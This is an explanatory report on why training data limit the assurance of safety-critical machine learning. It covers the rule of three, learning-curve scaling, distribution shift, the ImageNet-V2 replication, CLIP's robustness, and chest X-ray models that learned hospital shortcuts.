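# The limits of training data for high-assurance machine learning

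## What a learned system takes from its data, and what high assurance demands

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. Developers choose a flexible mathematical function, an algorithm adjusts it until its outputs agree with the examples, and the finished function then handles new inputs. Hospitals use such software to read medical images, and carmakers use it to detect people in the road. Mistakes in either use can kill, so engineers who work on these systems ask for high assurance, meaning strong evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system's rate of dangerous failure is below a very low stated limit.

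Older technology has met limits of this sort. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites this airline industry figure as an example of what safety engineering can achieve.

Learned software is harder to assure because people can trust it only as far as its examples are correct, match the conditions of use and cover what happens there. Correct examples are expensive, and they usually differ from the conditions of use and contain too few of the rare events that matter.

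### How a detector learns

To build a program that finds pedestrians in images from a car's camera, developers collect many road images, and for each one a person draws a box around every pedestrian and names what is in the box. The answer attached to an example is its label. The training data are the examples from which the system learns its behaviour. The developers also keep some examples, the test data, out of training and use them afterwards to estimate how often the system errs.

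The detector itself is a function f(x; θ). Here x is an image, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the function, of which a modern neural network has millions or billions. A loss function ℓ scores each mistake: a pedestrian missed, a lamp post taken for a person, a box in the wrong place. Training means searching for values of θ that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

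L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

where y_i is the label of image x_i. The algorithm runs some images through the function, computes the loss, shifts every number in θ slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. At no point does anyone tell the program what a pedestrian is. It has the images and the labels to go on, and that is all.

The procedure rarely brings the loss to zero. The National Academies committee points out that even when the loss does reach zero, nothing guarantees zero loss on images that arrive after deployment. Mathematicians have proved bounds on that later loss, but the bounds depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

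### Data as specification

For an ordinary safety component, such as a brake controller, engineers write down what the component must do and then check the code against that document. Nobody can write such a document for the detector, because nobody can specify in pixel values what a person looks like, so the training examples take its place. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to gather safety evidence for learned components, describes the training data as encoding the developers' requirements for the model.

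Every accident and judgement call in the labelling therefore becomes part of the requirement. Ashmore and colleagues show that some labels have no clear right answer, using the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. If half the annotators choose one and half the other, the detector learns their inconsistency. Even a faultless dataset can specify the wrong system, as a collection of German road signs would for a car meant for Britain.

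A deeper difficulty is that a list of examples covers only those examples, while a written requirement such as "detect every person within 50 metres" can also cover cases its author never imagined. Since no one can collect every camera image in combination with every reading from the car's laser scanner, the National Academies committee concludes that a specification made of data will always be incomplete. Even a small grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^65,536 forms, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, but the ones a road camera could produce are still far too many to collect.

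Safety then depends on an assumption that the committee calls a form of smoothness. An input that lies between training examples should get a response that lies between their labels. If the training data show a man in a grey coat at 20 metres and at 30, the detector should find him at 25. The committee uses "between" loosely, and concedes that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this condition.

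There are reasons to doubt this for images in particular. Every picture is far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel, so it is hard even to define which inputs the data cover. Researchers have also found cases where smoothness fails. They added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a school bus, and a well-known image classifier labeled it an ostrich. An attacker has to design such a pattern, and a car may never meet one by chance, but the example shows that small changes to an input do not always produce small changes in the output.

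The function can also vary smoothly with the wrong feature. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal connection with it. The committee mentions a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, and medical software has learned similar shortcuts from X-rays. When the test images have the same backgrounds as the training images, a program that relies on a shortcut appears to have learned the task.

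Engineers can make the problem smaller by limiting the conditions in which a system is meant to work, for instance to motorways by day in dry weather. These stated conditions, which cover places, weather, traffic and users, are called the operational design domain. Developers still have to decide what counts as normal within it. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish inputs that the environment produces, such as images taken with a fly on the camera lens, from those that a broken system produces, such as images taken through a cracked lens, and say the data should cover both. The National Academies committee wants designers to state how much data each learned component needs and in which ways the data must vary. It adds that the tools for writing and meeting such requirements are still inadequate.

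### The distance between 95 percent and one in a billion

*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar in which George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with a performance of "95 or 97 percent", while builders of safety-critical systems would like error rates of 10^-9, one in a billion. The committee similarly notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with object names and long used to compare image classifiers, while standards for safety-critical software allow for subsystems that fail less than once in a billion. It calls the difference "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

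Comparing the two figures takes some care because they have different units. Five percent is a share of images. Safety engineers usually state a limit such as 10^-9 per hour of operation, and they count dangerous failures of the system rather than wrong answers by one of its parts. A car's camera takes many pictures a second. If the detector missed a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and each miss were independent of the last, the chance of seven misses in a row would be 0.05^7, which is less than one in a billion.

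The detector's misses are correlated, because a person it misses in one frame is wearing the same dark coat against the same dark hedge in the next. Checking more frames therefore helps with random noise but does little about a gap in the training data. Adding a second kind of sensor helps more, as does making the car slow down when its software's confidence is low. The committee recommends such designs because it does not expect the perception software ever to be perfect.

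Average accuracy can also hide serious failures. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, another member of the committee, said in the same webinar that machine-learning research has mostly focused on average accuracy, whereas safety work is concerned with the worst case. A detector that misses three pedestrians in every hundred at random can have the same 97% accuracy as one that misses nearly everyone in a wheelchair.

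### The rule of three

How much testing would it take to show that a failure rate is really as low as one in a billion? Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with some unknown probability p, and that the misses are independent. The chance that it finds n pedestrians in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers have watched n successes and no failure, and they want to know how large p could be before so clean a run would be a surprise. By convention they draw the line at a 5% chance:

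(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If a detector finds 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, its miss rate is below about one in 1,000 with the same confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but the test is too small to show that.

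Drug safety specialists rely on the same rule. A drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial of n patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives 3/n as the upper limit on that risk. The paper also applies the rule to subgroups, such as an age band. If only 30 of the 3,000 pedestrians used wheelchairs, the detector's clean record bounds its miss rate for wheelchair users at about one in ten.

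If the limit is 10^-9 dangerous failures an hour and each hour of operation counts as one trial, setting 3/n equal to 10^-9 gives n = 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 340 years. The same arithmetic in miles has shaped the argument over self-driving cars. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers respond by retraining the software, the hours on the old version no longer count directly as trials of the new one.

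Engineers have never shown a conventional component to be this reliable by testing alone. They also inspect the design, add redundant parts and prove properties of the code. Learned systems lack much of that support. Formal proof methods for neural networks cover narrow properties and do not scale to large networks, so, according to the National Academies committee, verification has to rely on testing.

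### The learning curve

The rule of three gives the cost of demonstrating a low failure rate. Getting there in the first place is another matter, and for this engineers use the learning curve, a plot of error against the amount of training data. In many experiments it follows the formula

error = a · n^(−α) + c

where n is the number of training examples. The constant a sets the overall scale: halve a, and the part of the error that data can remove is half as large at every n. The exponent α sets how fast that part falls as data accumulate. The constant c is a floor that remains however large n grows. Some of the floor comes from the world, since no camera can see a child behind a parked van. Some comes from wrong labels, and some from a model too small to use what the data contain.

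Designers can solve the formula for n to find that they need n = ((error − c)/a)^(−1/α) examples to reach a given error. There is no solution for a target at or below c.

Suppose α = 0.3 and, generously, c = 0. To cut the error by a factor of 1,000, the developers must multiply the data by a factor k such that k^0.3 = 1,000, which gives k = 1,000^(1/0.3) = 10^10. A team that began with a million images would need ten quadrillion. Even halving the error takes about ten times the data.

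An exponent of 0.3 is a fair choice for this kind of task. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu made the first broad measurement in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They shuffled each dataset, cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, trained models on every portion and scored them all on one held-out set. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but they found that α, which they write with a minus sign, usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For the share of ImageNet pictures in which the model's first guess was wrong, α was 0.309.

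The power law did not hold for the smallest datasets, where models trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class did no better than guessing. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope. Later work slightly qualifies that last result. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says the exponent can depend on how developers prepare the data and on how the network learns. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as specific to the task and the kind of data, with theoretical links to the data's geometry.

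A more recent study measured a task closer to the pedestrian detector's. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network at NVIDIA to turn camera images into a driving path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of recorded driving. They measured the distance between the car's predicted and true positions three seconds ahead. The exponent was about 0.40, somewhat better than the 0.309 for first guesses on ImageNet, but the floor was high, at 0.543 on a scale where the worst model's error is 1. At 8,192 hours the fitted error is about 0.58, so unlimited further data of the same sort would remove less than 7% of the remaining error. They estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement 273,000 more, or 33 times everything they had.

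Even these estimates may be too optimistic. When the team fitted the curve to data up to 2,048 hours, the curve predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192. However, a larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so part of the apparent floor was due to the small model.

The exponents look alike until one works out what they cost.

| Task and measure | α | Data needed to halve the error above the floor |
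|---|---|---|
| Value from theory | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Driving path, distance error (Naumann and colleagues) | 0.396 | about 6 times |
| ImageNet, wrong first guesses (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| German–English translation, word-piece errors (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next word, loss (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

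The last column is calculated from the exponents, and the measures differ too much to rank the tasks. Some exponents are even lower. For satellite images, *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.03 for the loss during training, so halving that loss would take ten billion times as much data.

None of these experiments came close to an error rate of one in a billion, so extending their curves that far is guesswork. It is also optimistic, because it assumes the error rate has no floor above zero. If testers count errors by comparing the detector with human labels, the labels could be wrong no more than once in a billion for the count to be meaningful.

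### Cost, mismatch and insufficiency

The first obstacle to better data is cost. Someone must drive the car, store the recordings and label the objects in them, and medical images need a specialist doctor to label them. The best data are in-situ data, recorded where and how the system will be used. Ashmore and colleagues observe that data from the system's own operation are relevant by definition, but that developers can seldom get enough of them. The finished car and its final cameras do not exist when training starts, and people cannot stage real near-collisions with children. So developers use whatever data are available. In Frueh's report, Dietterich complained that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business, collected far from the setting where the technology will be used.

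A distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, in a dataset or in the world. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs the system receives in use. The National Academies committee traces it to three causes. First, the training data may cover part of the operational design domain poorly, as when a detector trained on clean stop signs has to recognize one in heavy snow. Second, the data may come from a simulator, which developers use because real recordings of rare dangers are scarce. The simulation gap is the difference between such simulated or staged data and what the system receives in use. Third, the mix of cases may change so that rare ones become common. The committee's example is a medical program trained at a university hospital and then installed in one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

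Textbooks classify shifts by what changes rather than by why. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, for example when more of the images are taken at night. In label shift, the proportions of the answers change, as when a car moves from a motorway to a street beside a school. In concept shift, the right answer for the same image changes, for example because a regulator decides that people on electric scooters now count as pedestrians. Training on more night images might fix the covariate shift, but after the concept shift the old labels are wrong and the developers have to replace them.

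The usual check for mismatch is external validation, testing on data from a place or time absent from the training data. It can expose a system that has learned the peculiarities of one city or hospital, but it covers only the places and times the testers thought of.

Training data would still be insufficient even if money were plentiful and the data exactly matched the conditions of use, because representativeness and completeness conflict. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in a dataset match those met in use. Completeness is how fully the dataset covers the relevant combinations of conditions, including rare ones. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 is a wheelchair user crossing in snow at night. A perfectly representative set of a million pedestrians contains ten of them. Training lowers the average loss, and detecting these ten correctly would lower it very little, since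 missing them all would add only 0.001 percentage points to the detector's error rate.

The driving experiments show a mild version of this. In the data of Naumann and colleagues, the car was keeping its lane 92% of the time. Adding two cameras improved lane changes and turns by 4 to 5% but barely changed the overall score. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated performance on most manoeuvres rose steadily with more training data, but there were so few cases of reversing that the results varied widely. The researchers saw no collisions in reversing once training passed 5,000 scenes. By the rule of three, zero collisions in so few cases is weak evidence that the true collision rate is low.

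### Data to learn from and data to prove with

The learning curve gives the amount of data a system needs to become good, and the rule of three gives the amount its makers need to show that it is. These amounts can be very different. NVIDIA's largest training set held 8,192 hours of driving, but showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours, about 370,000 times as much. A detector could in principle reach that rate after modest training, but no one would have enough data to know.

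Training and testing also call for different proportions of rare cases. Developers may do well to include wheelchairs, snow and darkness in the training data far more often than they naturally occur, so that errors on these cases have more influence on what the algorithm learns. The National Academies committee favours an approach of this sort, in which engineers divide the operational design domain into scenarios and set a required accuracy for each. To estimate the overall failure rate, however, testers need data in the natural proportions, or must know those proportions well enough to weight the results.

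The same examples cannot be used for both training and verification. A detector may have memorised the pictures it trained on, so success on them is no evidence about new ones. A test set also becomes training data in effect if developers study the system's failures on it and adjust the system until they disappear. Ashmore and colleagues therefore want separate data for verification, as does the committee, which would also have a separate team collect it.

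The two formulas share an assumption that separation does not remove. In the rule of three, p is an average over the conditions the testers chose, so it applies only to use under a similar mix of conditions. For example, a detector might miss one pedestrian in a million by day and one in a thousand at night. If 1% of the test takes place at night, the average miss rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. In a car that does half its driving at night, the same detector's miss rate is about 50 in 100,000, some 45 times higher. The rule also needs independent trials, and a thousand cars running identical software on the same few streets provide fewer of those than their hours suggest.

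The learning curve has the same dependence because of how researchers measure it. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their data so that every portion would resemble the whole. Naumann and colleagues trained and tested on separate geographic regions, but matched the proportions of motorway and town, day and night, and dry and wet road. Their curve therefore predicts error on more driving of the same kind. When the trained networks controlled a simulated car, the distance it covered before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data, while the error on recorded driving kept falling. They think this is partly because a car that steers by its own predictions drifts into positions that the human drivers in the recordings never got into. Differences between the simulator and real video may also have contributed, though training on altered images did not help.

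The theory behind both formulas assumes a single distribution that never changes, but the National Academies committee says that it does change in real applications. Developers can look for differences they already suspect, such as in the share of night driving. But the committee found that, for the unfamiliar inputs that matter most, nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in all the important ways.

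## The rebuilt ImageNet test: measuring the cost of a small mismatch

When a classifier fails in a new setting, many things have usually changed at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the failure. Recht, Roelofs and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to change almost nothing except the pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they built a second ImageNet test set by following the procedure used for the first, then tested a decade's worth of image classifiers on it.

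### Repeating the recipe

ImageNet's makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for 1,000 kinds of object and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed each one. Recht and colleagues repeated the searches, using photographs uploaded in about the same years. Their workers saw grids of 48 candidates beside a definition of the object, and at least ten people judged each picture. The share of workers who pick a picture is its selection frequency. A clear photograph of a throne might score 100%, while a photograph of a throne half-hidden behind a person might score 60%.

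The team included some of the original test pictures in the grids, so it had selection frequencies for them too. For each kind of object, it then drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched the spread among the original ones, and checked the labels by hand. These 10,000 new pictures are known as ImageNet-V2.

Every classifier did worse on them, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that turned the field towards deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Allowed five guesses per picture, the best classifier still dropped from 96% to 90%, which the team equates to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, though, and a straight line describes nearly all the results:

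new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent.

These classifiers are long out of date. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on the original test, which it claims is a record for a frozen network with one simple layer fitted on top. Projected along the 2019 line, that score would correspond to about 79% on ImageNet-V2, though some networks have since scored above the line.

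### Why accuracy fell

Let e and e′ be a classifier's error rates on the old and new test pictures, and let E and E′ be the rates it would have on an endless supply of pictures collected in each of the two ways. Then

e′ − e = (E − e) + (E′ − E) + (e′ − E′)

The last bracketed term is the random error from sampling the new images. With 10,000 images, chance shifts the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, and about two points at 99.99%, so it cannot produce the eleven-point drop.

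The bracket E − e is the damage from tuning. Researchers had compared their designs on the same test pictures for almost ten years, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with those pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one, whereas familiarity should have made the latest, most heavily tuned classifiers gain the least on new pictures. Recht and colleagues admit that every classifier could still have suffered a penalty of the same size, but the result rules out the usual kind of overfitting, which gets worse over time.

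That leaves E′ − E, a difference between the two collections. To see how much the cleaning step could matter, the team drew two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates.

| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
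| The ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets have correct labels and pictures from the same website. A detail of data cleaning that few users of a classifier would think to ask about changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best network in the study and the weakest of AlexNet's successors.

Models scored lower on the matched set than on the old test, even though its pictures had a slightly higher average selection frequency (0.73 against 0.71) and so should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this discrepancy to noise. A frequency based on ten workers is a rough estimate, and the Flickr pool held many poor pictures, some of which scored well by luck and got into the new test. They compare this to tossing a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that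 land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but ten more tosses will show that they are fair.

When 40 new workers judged each picture, they agreed with its label 85.2% of the time on average for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

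Their correction explains most of the drop, but the classifiers still get those pictures wrong, and people do about equally well on both sets. This is discouraging for anyone who has to match training data to conditions of use, because careful researchers had identified the variable that mattered most, measured it and tried to match it. They still missed by four or five points, which lowered accuracy by about eight points.

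### Height above the line

Suppose one classifier falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another from 90% to 76%. The first loses less, but the second is still slightly better on the new data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that robustness needs a measure of its own, separate from accuracy. They plot each classifier's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old and fit a line β to ordinary classifiers. The effective robustness of a classifier f is its height above that line:

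ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

The line gives a classifier's expected score on the new test based on its score on the old test, and ρ is the amount by which its actual score exceeds that.

One example is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their accompanying text from the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of CLIP's smaller versions scored 63.4% on the old test and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2. For an ordinary classifier with the same score on the old test, the 2019 line gives 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2% on ImageNet-V2. This version's effective robustness is therefore 56.0 − 50.2 = 5.8 points.

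ResNet-152, an ordinary network in the 2019 study, scored 78.3% on the original test and 67.0% on the new one. The line predicts 66.7% on the new test, so its effective robustness is only 0.3 points. Yet it gets 33% of the new pictures wrong, while this version of CLIP gets 44% wrong. Effective robustness measures how well accuracy holds up when the data changes, so a classifier can have high effective robustness and still make more mistakes than others.

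Taori and colleagues examined 204 classifiers, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust. Researchers had developed most of these features against synthetic changes, such as noise, blur or artificial fog added to existing pictures. Robustness to these changes carried over little, if at all, to new photographs. The main exceptions on ImageNet-V2 were networks trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. One trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

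### What lifted CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which uses one network to turn an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs so that an image and its own text produced similar lists, while mismatched pairs did not. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a throne", one for each kind of object, and chooses the closest. It can therefore take the ImageNet test "zero-shot", without having trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

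*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the loss of accuracy under natural shifts shrank by up to 75%. On ImageNet-V2, the loss roughly halved, from 12 points to 6. The paper argues that this is to be expected because a model cannot exploit the quirks of a dataset it never trained on.

But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Its robustness may have come from language, since a caption contains more information than a one-word label, or from the quantity or variety of its training data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

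To test whether training on language explained CLIP's robustness, researchers traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one network on the pictures and this text, as in CLIP, and an equivalent one on the same pictures and their ordinary labels. Both followed the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training from the text half of the finished CLIP raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

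Then they tried to reproduce the robustness gain with almost no language. They took about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection and trained a network on the images alone. For the last stage of training, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet's objects, used those names as labels for 1.7 million pictures, and discarded the captions. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and the two had similar effective robustness.

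The amount of training data alone did not explain the lift either. Earlier experiments had shown that discarding training pictures at random lowers accuracy on both tests together, so a classifier moves down the line without leaving it. More data of the same kind therefore raises accuracy on both tests but leaves the gap between them where the line predicts. Fang and colleagues also varied the wording of the phrases that CLIP compares with a photograph and tried other training methods that compare pairs of images, but neither explained the lift.

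They conclude that the more diverse training distribution is the main cause. Their experiments give stronger evidence for the effect of distribution than for the effect of diversity. Robustness changed when they changed where the pictures came from, but they did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed. The YFCC pictures come from Flickr, like most of ImageNet, but people selected them differently. This again suggests that the filtering step matters, as it did in the rebuilt test.

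Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, widened the comparison to six sources of captioned pictures, including Wikipedia, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock and selected Reddit forums. They trained CLIP models on each source separately. On ImageNet-V2, the models from all six sources fell on the same line. On other tests, the best source varied. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and the Reddit pictures gave the most robustness on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in odd positions and places.

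Adding variety by combining sources did not improve on the better source's effective robustness. Nguyen and colleagues mixed YFCC with LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from across the web, keeping the total at 15 million. The mixture's effective robustness fell between those of the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pictures from both sources gave the same pattern. A second source can therefore raise accuracy and still leave a model less robust than one trained on the better source alone.

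### Near copies and drawings

A collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures may contain the test pictures or very similar ones. If so, CLIP's gain would come from having trained on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this on LAION. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the test picture. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining pictures, which were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's training data was.

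For ImageNet-V2, the procedure removed about 274,000 of 201 million pictures, and accuracy went from 59.7% to 59.8%, so near copies did not explain the gain there. On a test made of sketches, it removed 8.3 million pictures and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% or so expected of an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same score on photographs. The team inferred that similarity to the test was a minor factor and that CLIP had learned features that generalise.

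A year later, much the same group revised that inference in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). Deleting the pictures nearest to each test sketch leaves many other sketches, so the network may never see a drawing of a particular test dog but still learns what drawings look like. The group labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels and used the classifiers to extract 57 million pictures, almost all of them photographs. They also found that at least 6.4% of the collection from the 2023 experiment was still renditions.

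A CLIP model trained only on the photographs averaged 22.0% on tests made of renditions, while one trained on a random LAION sample of the same size averaged 40.7%. On tests made of photographs, the two scored nearly the same, 36.9% and 37.6%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the training photographs with renditions, the score on renditions rose to 40.5% and the score on photographs did not fall.

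The CLIP model trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on the photographic tests, including ImageNet-V2, so web data seem to help with new photographs for reasons other than copying. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize from photographs to drawings came from drawings in the training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise suggests that overlap may account for part of CLIP's reputation, and found that CLIP handles synthetic changes poorly.

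### Newer models

*IronViT* (2026) still uses ImageNet-V2, along with the original ImageNet and three other shifted versions, to compare recent vision networks zero-shot. PE-Core and SigLIP2, both trained directly on pictures and text as CLIP was, have the best averages. *Perception Encoder* (2025), the PE-Core paper, restores the classes missing from the usual cut-down version of the ObjectNet test, arguing that the cut-down version is biased.

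Small changes to images still lower accuracy. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a blur like that of frosted glass lowers the zero-shot accuracy of a larger CLIP model on ImageNet by 9.4%. Much newer models also lose accuracy when the data change. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives results for current general-purpose models on a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% on the out-of-distribution ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%.

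Astra's 12 points can't be compared directly with the 12 points of 2019 because the tasks are too different. The models also took the puzzles without special training, so part of the gap may only mean that the second set is harder. Still, Astra, whose training data was vastly broader than ImageNet, got 19.4% wrong on one part of the benchmark and 7.4% on the other. A developer who had seen only the easier part would have badly underestimated its error rate on the other.

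### From average accuracy to a failure rate

Larger and more varied data only partly solve the problem of distribution shift. Broad web data halved the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which years of work on algorithms had failed to do. Such data help most when they contain the kind of picture the model is later given, and the experiment with drawings suggests that filling a known gap can be fairly easy. But a developer who had never thought of drawings would not have known about the gap, because the model's score on photographs was excellent.

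Even a perfect score on ImageNet-V2 would fall far short of high assurance. By the rule of three, 10,000 correct answers without an error would show only that the error rate on such pictures is probably below 3 in 10,000. The test has only ten pictures of each kind of object, and ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Showing that the error rate is probably below one in a billion would take 3 billion correct answers without an error, on more than seven times as many pictures as CLIP trained on.

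The average is also taken over a mix of pictures that exists only in the test. ImageNet-V2 contains ten pictures of each kind of object, however common the object is, and includes only pictures that workers could recognise. The pictures that matter most for safety may be ones the workers would have left out.

A small mismatch may also matter more as failures become rarer. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

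Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Harder pictures raise μ, and if their spread stays the same, this lowers the quantity inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. For the best classifier of 2019, whose errors rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, the drop was about 0.36, which multiplied its errors by 1.6. For a system that errs once in a billion on the old pictures, the same drop would multiply errors by about nine. The team offers the model only to illustrate why classifiers fall on a line, and nobody has tested it anywhere near such low error rates. If the model is even roughly right, a mismatch that looks tolerable at 80% accuracy could put a system far over a limit of one error in a billion, and a test of 10,000 pictures would not reveal it.

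## Chest X-ray readers that learned to recognise the hospital

The new test pictures in ImageNet-V2 were collected to match the originals in almost every respect. Hospitals cannot match their X-rays this closely, because they buy different machines, process the images differently and treat different patients. A network trained at one hospital and used at another is therefore exposed to several kinds of distribution shift at once. The machines also leave traces in the images that show which hospital they came from. A network can use these traces as a shortcut, because the hospital is a good clue to how ill the patient is likely to be.

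### Three sources of X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

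Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, a program labelled the images using the radiologists' reports, and it counted a case as pneumonia even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

The team trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external validation. They measured each network by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

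| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on X-rays from their own. Neither did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margins of error there are wide.

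The odd result is the pooled AUC of 0.931, because the network trained on both sources ranks the images of either hospital alone far less well. Many of the pairs in the pooled test compare a sick patient at Mount Sinai with a healthy one at NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. When Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

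In a clinic, the difference would mean many more false alarms. With its threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flags 29% of the pneumonia-free X-rays in the pooled test. With the threshold reset for each source, it wrongly flags 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at both NIH and Indiana. Training on two hospitals may still have helped, since this network had the best Indiana score of the three, but the pooled test greatly exaggerated its performance.

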